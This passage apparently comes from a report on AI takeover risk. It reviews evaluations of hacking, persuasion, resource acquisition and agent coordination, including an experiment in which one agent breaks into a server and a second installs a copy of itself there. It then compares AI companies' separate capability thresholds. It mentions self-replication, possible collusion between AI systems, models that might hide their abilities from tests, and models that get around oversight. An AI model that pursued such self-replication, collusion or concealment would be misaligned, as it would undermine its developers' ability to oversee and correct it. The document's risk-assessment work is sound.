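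Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Someone who used only the elite challenges could have reported that GPT-6 Astra failed a hacking test. A few months later, AISI reported that the model had succeeded every time in a different hacking test.

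Together, the results show that AI can now break into some well-protected networks without human help. An estimate of takeover risk that depends on AI being bad at hacking is therefore out of date. But breaking into one network does not show that an AI could keep what it gained, or gain enough to resist governments.

### Persuasion, resources and coordination

The evidence about persuasion is thinner. Uuk and colleagues reviewed two studies, a 2025 randomised trial and a 2024 test of whether models could sabotage people's decisions. Models did better than the comparison groups or baselines, but the trial's participants were too similar to one another to represent the public, and the people in the other study were cooperative and under time pressure. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. These findings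 show that AI can be persuasive, but not whether it could win over officials who had reasons to distrust it and time to consult one another.

RepliBench, from 2025, included tests of obtaining resources, such as computing power. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 types of task. Those tasks also include stealing weights, setting up copies and keeping them running, so the result doesn't measure the ability to obtain resources alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also far behind current models. Air and colleagues' own experiment provides newer evidence about one part of obtaining resources, because an AI that hacks a server gains computing power without paying for it. The experiment provides no evidence that an AI could get enough money or hardware to threaten a country.

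The experiment also tested a simple form of coordination. After breaking into the target, a Qwen agent passed the login details to a second agent, which was supposed to install the copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second agent found the necessary files in only about 40% of those. This handover was the largest source of failure. Better instructions or software might have fixed it, and Claude Opus 4.6, which ran as a single agent, did not need a helper.

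Both agents had the same task, so the experiment did not test whether AI systems with different owners would secretly work together against people. TakeOverBench does not list coordination as a separate capability, even for its collusion scenario. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues name adversarial testing of groups of agents as a research priority. Until researchers have good tests of collusion, the lack of a positive result should count as very weak evidence that AI systems can't collude.

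### Separate thresholds at AI companies

The leading developers' safety policies mostly treat dangerous capabilities separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a table of capability thresholds, each with the extra protections the company recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* divides capabilities into "tracked" and "research" categories. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

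OpenAI sets separate "High" and "Critical" thresholds for each category it tracks. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, reported that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, which applies to models that can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set separate "critical capability levels" for areas such as hacking and AI research. But for models that might deceive their developers, it combined situational awareness and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight).

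Under a policy with separate thresholds, the company responds when a model crosses any one of them. This avoids the mistake that would clear 59% of models with all four capabilities, but it can miss a model that is fairly good at everything. Suppose each threshold is an 80% success rate, and a plan requires four independent steps. A model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time crosses no threshold but completes the plan 24% of the time. A model with a 90% success rate at one step and 10% at the other three crosses a threshold but completes the plan less than 0.1% of the time.

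Separate thresholds also don't protect against a capability that a company has stopped using as a trigger. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for autonomous replication, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model. These changes are defensible because takeover may not require self-replication, and a model that replicates by hacking may cross a hacking threshold first. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that hacking was the only category in the 2025 framework that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model that was highly persuasive but bad at hacking would not have triggered them.

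OpenAI's framework includes a "holistic risk assessment", but OpenAI uses it to help decide which capabilities to focus on. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes closer to assessing combinations. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It also assesses the risk from specific pathways. The argument therefore covers capability, propensity and opportunity, rather than relying on the absence of one particular ability. But these claims are not independent. For example, a model that can recognise tests might hide both its abilities and its misalignment.

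Crossing a threshold does not by itself make a catastrophe likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
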